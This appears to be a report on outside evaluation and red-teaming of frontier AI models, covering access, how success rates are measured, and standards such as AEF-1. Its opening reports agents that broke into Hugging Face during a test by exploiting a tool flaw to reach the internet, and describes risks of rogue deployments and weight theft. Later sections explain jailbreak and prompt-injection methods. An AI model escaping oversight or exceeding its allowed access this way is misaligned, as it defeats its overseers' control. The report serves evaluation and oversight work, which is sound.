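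Companies use their models internally long before the public does. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that during this period an agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, and that similar risks could arise even in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had turned an internal software tool into a message board and later exploited an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented this, because the harm happened earlier, but having someone monitor the models during development might have helped. OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

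METR has shown that outsiders can study AI agents in use inside the companies that develop them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using access to the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how staff used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A tester with only the finished product could not have reached that conclusion, because it depends partly on how the companies use and monitor their models.

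The other problem is that a model's safety depends on company procedures, so the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, a tester who attacked the public product would have learned that the guardrails worked, but nothing about the places where OpenAI ran its models without them. An evaluator needs to know whether monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when it raises an alert.

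The UK AISI has proposed that evaluators test a model when it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks during training, when the developer makes a major change such as adding web search, and when outside advances let users get more out of it. This would fix much of the timing problem and require less access than placing permanent staff inside the company. Evaluators would still depend on the developer to tell them when a model in training had passed the benchmark threshold, and they would leave company procedures largely unexamined.

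### Leaks, theft and staff time

Deeper access creates risks and extra work for developers. Charnock and colleagues, who favour it, acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. A skilled outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and deeper access makes this easier. People who test for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise the access, often when they are busy preparing a launch.

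Hurel and colleagues collected examples of leaks. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning open to anyone. They note that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but it is a poor argument against supervised access, because Meta had given researchers copies of the model, and an evaluator who works on the developer's servers does not need one.

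Their report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. It rates the risks of each kind of access. Permission to modify a model's internals comes out as the most dangerous, while ordinary queries and test results are among the least, though none is free of risk. The ratings are expert judgements and the report calls them indicative. It then proposes controls, including:

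- secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where testers can work with the weights, and systems that block exports;
- isolated environments for fine-tuning;
- hardware security keys, and logins that expire automatically;
- screening of personnel, and logging and review of their sessions;
- contracts that require evaluators to delete data, protect intellectual property and report breaches.

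These arrangements protect well against theft of the weights because testers can run their analysis where the model is already hosted and take away only the results. Charnock and colleagues say enclaves are still cumbersome for very large computations, but a restricted interface or a supervised visit can already provide much of the same protection. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts can be handled with standard security measures. Having testers fine-tune a separate copy that the developer later deletes also reduces the danger of modification, since the changes never reach customers. Making fine-tuning safer is important because it was the most effective tool in the UK AISI's experiment.

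The controls offer less protection once an evaluator has learned about a jailbreak or a clever training method. An enclave can't erase that knowledge, so developers have to rely on vetting and contracts. Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses over intellectual property. Broad clauses could do damage because, as Apollo Research argues, much of an outside evaluator's value comes from building up expertise across several developers.

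These safeguards do least to address concerns about staff time, because someone has to run the enclaves, vet the visitors and read the logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single liaison officer at each company, which should reduce negotiation, but most of the supervision would remain.

Testers may also need to keep their questions hidden from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the questions reach the developer's training data, even by accident, a good score no longer means much. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise want remote evaluations to protect both sides. Session logging works against this, since a developer that reviews every query can read the whole test. Sealing the logs unless someone suspects a breach would be one solution, but the RUSI controls do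 not include this.

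## Why are red-teaming results hard to compare?

Two teams with identical access to the same frontier model can report very different results. Testers often summarise an exercise as an attack success rate, but they calculate it in two ways. Some teams divide successful attempts by all attempts, while others count a harmful request as a success if at least one attempt worked. The rate also depends on the harm the team looks for, the testers' skill and effort, the model's settings, how severe an answer must be to count, who judges it and when the team stops. Reports often omit these details.

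### What counts as a success

A team first chooses requests that the model should refuse. If the requests are mild, the attack success rate will be high because the model has little reason to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had written to test AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original researchers had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as if the attacks had defeated OpenAI's ban on political uses.

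Teams also disagree about how harmful an answer must be to count as a successful attack. One team may count anything other than a refusal, while another counts only answers that would really help someone cause harm. For example, SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra produced answers that helped with evading DNA screening but used a harmless sequence. These would be successes under the first standard but only near misses under the second.

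Large exercises produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have software judge them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same harmful requests. The success rate was 100% when the software only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal check by hand.

A judge's mistakes can also make one model look safer than another. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

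(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two models that each answer harmfully 50% of the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. On the second, it flags 76% and 16%. The measured rates of harmful answers are then 60% and 46%, although the models are equally safe. Similarly, in practice, automated judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, an error they rarely made with other models.

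One remedy is to use several judges. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This removes many one-off errors, but judges that share a blind spot will still make the same mistake.

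Without an agreed judge, a dispute may have no clear answer. Anthropic said its internal and external red-teaming had ensured that Claude Fable 5 could not be easily jailbroken. SecurityWeek reported that soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics, and posted screenshots. Both could be right, because Pliny described a sophisticated method and the jailbreak may not have been easy. The screenshots alone also don't establish how much the information would help an attacker.

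### Testers, settings and stopping rules

The Frontier Model Forum says that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new attacks. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort spent on bringing out the most a model can do. A team that writes one prompt per request will usually get less from a model than a team that builds tools for it or keeps a conversation going for an hour.

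More effort doesn't raise every model's figure equally, so it can change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed frontier models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. The result is still plausible, because a model that is good at refusing blunt requests can still fail to notice where a conversation is heading.

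Results also depend on settings that a customer can change. In another test, Cisco used the same prompts and software on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. Attacks over several turns succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on.

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, with attack success rates from 0% to 78.6% depending on the test conditions. Anthropic tested the model against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

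The stopping rule can distort the reported success rate even if everything else is the same. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a team attacks until it succeeds once, then divides one by the number of attempts. On average it will report nearly 16%, because a success on the first or second try gives a rate of 100% or 50%. A team that sets the number of attempts in advance avoids this error.

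### One attempt or a hundred

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5%, that chance is 5% for one attempt, about 40% for ten and about 99% for a hundred. Two teams could therefore honestly report success rates of 5% and 99% for the same model if one counted single attempts and the other counted whether any of a hundred attempts succeeded.

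Some published comparisons use success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The comparison allowed the new attack 392 answers per request and the established attack only one. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

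Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a very simple attack on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They sent each harmful request unchanged 50 times, with the model set to answer more randomly than usual, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 sophisticated jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is only approximate, but much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repetition.

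The formula is less reliable when attempts are not independent or differ in their chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives real figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections against an older Anthropic model.

| Attempts | Formula with p = 5% | Claude Opus 4.5, formula with p = 4.7% | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
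| 1 | 5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, probably because p varies from one request to another. In an extreme case, a model might always comply with 5% of requests and never with the rest. The attack success rate would then be 5% whether each request was tried once or a hundred times. Most models probably fall between this case and the formula. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats p as unknown and estimates the risk from many attempts using a beta–binomial distribution, which allows p to vary.

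When the testers are human, the formula can instead underestimate the risk, because people learn from each refusal and their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance of success than their first. If the developer bans a suspicious account partway through, the chance falls again. A team that wants to know the success rate after a hundred attempts should therefore measure it instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

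### What a clean result proves

A model can still have a nonzero failure rate when a team finds no failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit, a method statisticians call the rule of three.

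A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for rude language, but it is worrying for help with a weapon, especially since an attacker can keep trying. By the formula above, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes almost 30,000 trials without a failure. The largest of the eight public test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts.

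Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had halved a 1% failure rate, a team would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur still considers these tests useful for common harms. For example, if a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, its failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

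That limit also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 3%.

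Kaur argues that when an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, a hundred prompts amount to one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would make a single failed attempt look like strong evidence of safety.

An evaluator can still learn more from a skilled campaign than from a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. These rates are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own by attacking reference models, including one known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

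Even a long series of failed attacks is evidence only about attacks like those tried. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison discussed a prompt-injection exercise in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone might have a more sophisticated approach (Willison, 2026). A Gray Swan contest supports his caution. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026).

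### Reviews of the field since 2024

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises from the first years of chatbots. It found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what to disclose. Crowdworkers and contest participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Some people with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder risks may have gone untested. The organisers of only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

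Experts were still complaining of the same problem a year later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) published the conclusions of a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Participants agreed that red-teaming had no established best practices. CSET called red-teaming results a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions and warned against treating them as an assurance of safety. It also called red-teaming highly subjective, because the organisers' guesses about how a model might cause harm determine which testers they recruit and what scenarios they set.

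The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that results are hard to compare. It says that small changes in wording or in a model's randomness setting can alter a result, and that frontier models may answer the same prompt differently each time. A team that repeats an exercise exactly may therefore get a different result.

Companies' own safety policies do little to fix this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the policies that 12 AI companies had published on managing catastrophic risks. The graders, who worked for the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers split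 the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the results.

Overall scores for the 12 companies ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on having outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on having outsiders replicate evaluations, but neither had made a firm commitment. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings. None set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so even comparable results would have no agreed pass mark.

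These grades are for written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI, for instance, let outsiders criticise its test method for gpt-oss. The grades also predate Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so that score should be treated with some caution. Grades from different groups are also hard to compare. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI graded only the policies, whereas other graders also consider things like safety research.

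### How much to standardise

Having everyone run the same test would make results easier to compare, but there are good arguments against doing so too soon. Once developers know the test, they can train models to pass it, and a good score would then show mainly that the developer had prepared. Kaur points out that a model may learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm, and then comply when the request is in the past tense or another language.

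Fixed tests also go out of date. A set of questions that a chatbot should refuse, for example, would not show whether an agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, and that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus.

The most serious drawback of a compulsory checklist would be that testers find fewer unexpected problems. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was a discovery of this kind. None of the 12 companies whose policies SaferAI graded scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk. A checklist could make this neglect worse by taking up the few weeks testers usually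 get.

None of this is a reason to leave reporting unstandardised. Developers can't easily game a requirement to state how many attempts testers made, and the requirement won't go stale when models change. Kaur proposes a template that includes:

- the harm and the kind of attacker;
- what counts as one trial, and whether testers adapted their prompts;
- the exact numbers of trials and successes, and of answers per prompt;
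- the highest failure rate consistent with the result.

Testers already have most of this information, yet Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator across nine public disclosures. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Even that figure is ambiguous, because Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Recent reporting remains uneven. According to a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score from an internal test, and Google published no such test for Gemini.

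Testers could also share a small common baseline. It might consist of fixed attempt counts, a judge whose errors the team has measured separately for each model, and a comparison with a version of the model without safeguards, which CSET recommends for tests of safeguards. An independent body could limit gaming by keeping the baseline's prompts secret and replacing them regularly. The Frontier Model Forum wants common ways of conducting, documenting and reporting assessments. A short baseline would partly meet that goal while leaving most of the testers' time free.

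Testers should use the remaining time to choose their own attacks and follow up anything odd. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that not all red-teaming can or should produce a measurement. Readers can compare models on the baseline, but they should treat the findings from this open search as a list of weaknesses to fix, because a longer list may only mean that the testers were better or had more time.

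## What standards exist, and what do they require?

The main standard written for outside evaluators of AI models is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. It sets out what access an evaluator needs, how independent it must be and what it must tell readers, but doesn't prescribe a test. Government institutes and standards bodies are working on test methods, but their documents so far mostly cover automated tests or AI in general, and few cover human red-teaming of frontier models. All of these documents, including AEF-1, are voluntary.

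### Who wrote AEF-1

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, SecureBio, the think tank RAND, a Princeton group that tests AI agents, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. It adds that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the EU, endorsed key provisions of the standard.

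*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among AEF-1's authors. They work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, the three organisations that the Forum cites as early adopters. The people who wrote the rules therefore know the work well, but these cases do not yet show whether an evaluator that had no part in the drafting would accept the rules.

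### What AEF-1 requires

SecureBio has published its own principles, which explain how it meets AEF-1 under five headings. They show what the requirements mean in practice.

**Access and resources.** As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, meaning it can send the model any input it chooses, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. This minimum is lower than the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which includes a helpful-only version of the model and 20 working days. SecureBio goes beyond the minimum by requesting versions close to the planned release and versions without filters or safety training. It lists the versions it received and states in its public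 report if its access was inadequate.

**Conflicts of interest.** Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, with specific questions about matters such as shareholdings and current jobs. An evaluator can therefore have many kinds of ties to a developer and still comply if it discloses them. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money. It reports which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

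**Analytic autonomy** requires that the evaluator control the scope and methods of its work and how it presents the results. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication but keeps control of the analysis and writing. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, which is hard to reconcile with this condition. An evaluator could meet the condition under such a contract only if OpenAI used its approval power only to protect confidential material.

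Readers need enough detail about an evaluation's methods and results to interpret them. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, which versions of the model it had access to and for how long. It also explains how any lack of access or time probably affected its judgement of the risk.

SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

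SecureBio also follows its own rules to stop developers from training on its tests. It keeps a private set of questions and regularly compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. It plants "canary strings", distinctive text that reveals whether a test has leaked, and gives developers only summary scores so they can't train a model for particular questions. SecureBio presents these rules as additions to AEF-1. An evaluator could meet AEF-1's conditions on independence and access and still publish a score inflated by leaked questions.

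### How an evaluator shows compliance

AEF-1 includes a checklist that the evaluator fills in for a particular evaluation and publishes with the results. Readers have to trust the evaluator's answers unless they can check them against other sources. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies, calls for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

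The letter gives three examples of early adoption. Transluce used AEF-1 for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its report on AI agents inside four companies, and SecureBio adopted it for all its assessments, including that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A METR report from November 2026 shows what this kind of disclosure can achieve. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an agreement that let the company redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important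 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Disclosing redactions is much better than silence, because readers know how much is missing. But they can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Requiring evaluators to disclose redactions doesn't limit how much a company may redact.

### The December 2026 critique

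The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he described ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and wealthy donors. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. He then examined the standard in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), and called its rules on conflicts of interest "full of loopholes".

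Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the rules of medical journals and scientific societies, which have long experience of industry influence on research. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the main medical-journal policy is about one. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and Bak-Coleman found that it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest.

The charges depend partly on how one reads Section 2.4. Its general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover most of the ties Bak-Coleman describes, but the checklist questions are much narrower. A less careful evaluator could answer every question truthfully and still omit a tie that the general rule covers.

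**Recent jobs and pending offers.** The checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can answer no. Bak-Coleman is right to criticise this gap. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and the report still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The case comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently revealed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it to.

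In another case, an economist who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's report about OpenAI and three other companies, but the AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced the economist's appointment and named OpenAI as the previous employer, but readers of the evaluation would have had to consult that separate document to find this out.

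**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 bars control only by the company under evaluation. Read literally, it would let OpenAI control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and that evaluator would have an obvious reason to be harsh. Section 2.4(3) would require disclosure of a competitor's shares but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. The gap is real, but Bak-Coleman's example of it is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. An investment isn't control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish control. The Forum's September 2026 letter sets a stricter rule for embedded evaluators, that no frontier AI company should own or govern them.

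**Family and friends.** AEF-1 addresses shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman invents a case to show what this leaves out. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts. The general rule would still require the man to disclose them, but it depends on his own judgement, so it is least reliable when he has a reason not to disclose.

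A donor who pays for an evaluation may hold a stake in the company being evaluated. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold such stakes without disclosing them. This is harder to fix than the question about jobs, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. The evaluator could ask large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies and report any donors who refuse.

**Future access.** Bak-Coleman rightly argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's worry about losing access to the developer's next model. The checklist covers a single evaluation, and the developer decides on future access later. Disclosing this dependence would add little, since nearly every evaluator who needs the developer's permission shares it. A remedy would have to bind the developer, for example by guaranteeing access for several releases whatever the evaluator finds.

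Adan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying who controlled the computing power, funding and model access that 12 African evaluation projects relied on. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources had partial independence at most. They point out that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access, and doesn't address whether those evaluators could get it on their own terms or keep it.

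Bak-Coleman's examples show that evaluators can satisfy the checklist while having ties that readers would want to know about. They don't show that any tie changed a finding, so calling the evaluations "clearly captured" goes too far. The Forum could easily close most of the gaps in the checklist by adding a look-back period, a question about job offers and a wider definition of family, and by extending Section 2.2 to competitors.

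### Guidance from the government institutes

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the closest thing to an agreed government view of how to test advanced models. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of government institutes, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, completed it in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is the network's first document of this kind. The network's members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK AISI says the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators and should make evaluations easier to compare.

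The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. Institutes can agree on these tests more easily because they can all run the same tasks with the same settings. The document doesn't cover human red-teaming, in which an expert may spend a week adapting each attack to the model's last reply. Common rules for automated tests are useful because these tests make up much of an evaluator's work, but the rules won't settle the disagreements about human red-teaming.

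Institutes can also agree on a testing method without all having the means to use it. Adan and colleagues found that in each of the network's three published joint testing exercises, the institutes leading the exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. It is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the tests.

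### NIST and ISO/IEC

In 2025 the US standards institute NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A zero draft is an early text that NIST writes with help from the public. NIST plans to submit the final version to a standards organisation led by the private sector, as a proposal for a voluntary standard. After that, NIST does not expect to maintain the text and will have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor.

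NIST intends the standard to be a general framework that helps an organisation choose tests to suit its system, the system's purpose and its stage of development. It won't recommend detailed methods, because AI and AI testing are changing too fast. That is reasonable for a document that covers every kind of AI, but it won't be much help to someone who wants to know how many attempts a jailbreak test should include.

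In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, covering practices that matter less for narrower systems. It offered its own technical reports as a source, which would bring developers' current practices into a public standard. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated tests of language models, known as AI 800-2, and the international network's document links to it.

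ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have a joint project specifically on red-teaming, TS 42119-7. Advai (2025), a British company that sells AI testing, described it in June 2025 as covering structured adversarial tests. It was then an approved work item (AWI), which means that a committee had accepted the project but the text was still at an early stage. ISO uses a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full international standard.

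Another part of the same series, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, is a draft technical specification on verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose). The methods include mathematical proofs that a system has a certain property and simulations of machines such as self-driving cars. These methods work best when engineers can state exactly what the system should do, but nobody has an exact specification of every harmful answer a chatbot should refuse.

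### The developers' recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote its report on third-party assessments for companies that are implementing their own safety policies. Under those policies, staff usually assess first whether a model has a dangerous capability, and then whether the safeguards are strong enough. The Forum says outsiders can help with both assessments through the confirmation, robustness and supplementation work described earlier.

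Its recommended elements, which include secure handling of sensitive material, minimal disclosure and more consistent reporting, mostly cover what developers need from an assessor. AEF-1 starts from what the evaluator needs, so the two documents differ most on access. If an evaluator asks for access to a model's internals under AEF-1 and the developer considers ordinary queries sufficient, neither document provides a way to settle the dispute.

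The report outlines how member companies carry out assessments "where appropriate". A company can therefore decide that an outside assessment isn't appropriate for a particular model and still follow the recommendations.

### Assurance levels

Even a well-run evaluation can give only as much confidence as its evidence allows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues' similarly named levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only what a tester receives.

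- **AAL-1** is close to the best current practice. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look beyond individual systems to how the whole company manages risk.
- **AAL-3** requires enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors can no longer assume that the records they receive are complete and honest.
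- **AAL-4** requires continuous verification that would hold up even against a company determined to deceive. This is the kind of assurance that governments might want before relying on an international agreement.

Suppose a company claims that it never runs its most capable model without monitoring. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy and interview the responsible staff. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the policy with a sample of usage logs. At the higher levels, it would also need to detect missing or falsified logs, perhaps by comparing them with independent records of computing use. This hypothetical example shows why each level costs more than the one before.

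Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This goal is ambitious but realistic, since a few evaluators have already seen internal records. The two highest levels will need new technical methods. In the meantime, readers could see from a label such as AAL-1 in a system card how much the testers had to rely on the company's own claims.

### The documents compared

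The table shows what each document mainly covers. A dash means that the subject is not a main focus. One of the documents, STREAM, is a reporting standard that METR staff contributed to. It sets out what companies should disclose to show that their tests are rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

| Document | Author and date | Force | Test method | Reporting | Evaluator competence | Independence |
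|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum, December 2025 | Voluntary; evaluators complete their own checklist | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| STREAM | Contributors include METR staff, 2025 | Voluntary | – | Yes, for chemical and biological tests | – | – |
| Best-practice document | International network of AI institutes, July 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Automated tests only | – | – | – |
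| Zero-draft outline on AI testing | NIST, 2025 | Early input to a voluntary standard | General framework | – | – | – |
| TS 42119-7 | ISO/IEC, at an early stage in June 2025 | Voluntary once published | Red-teaming | – | – | – |
| *Third-Party Assessments* | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | Recommendations from an industry body | General approaches | Calls for consistency | Secure handling of information | Methods only |
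| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Proposal | Strength of evidence | Yes | – | Yes |

### Remaining gaps

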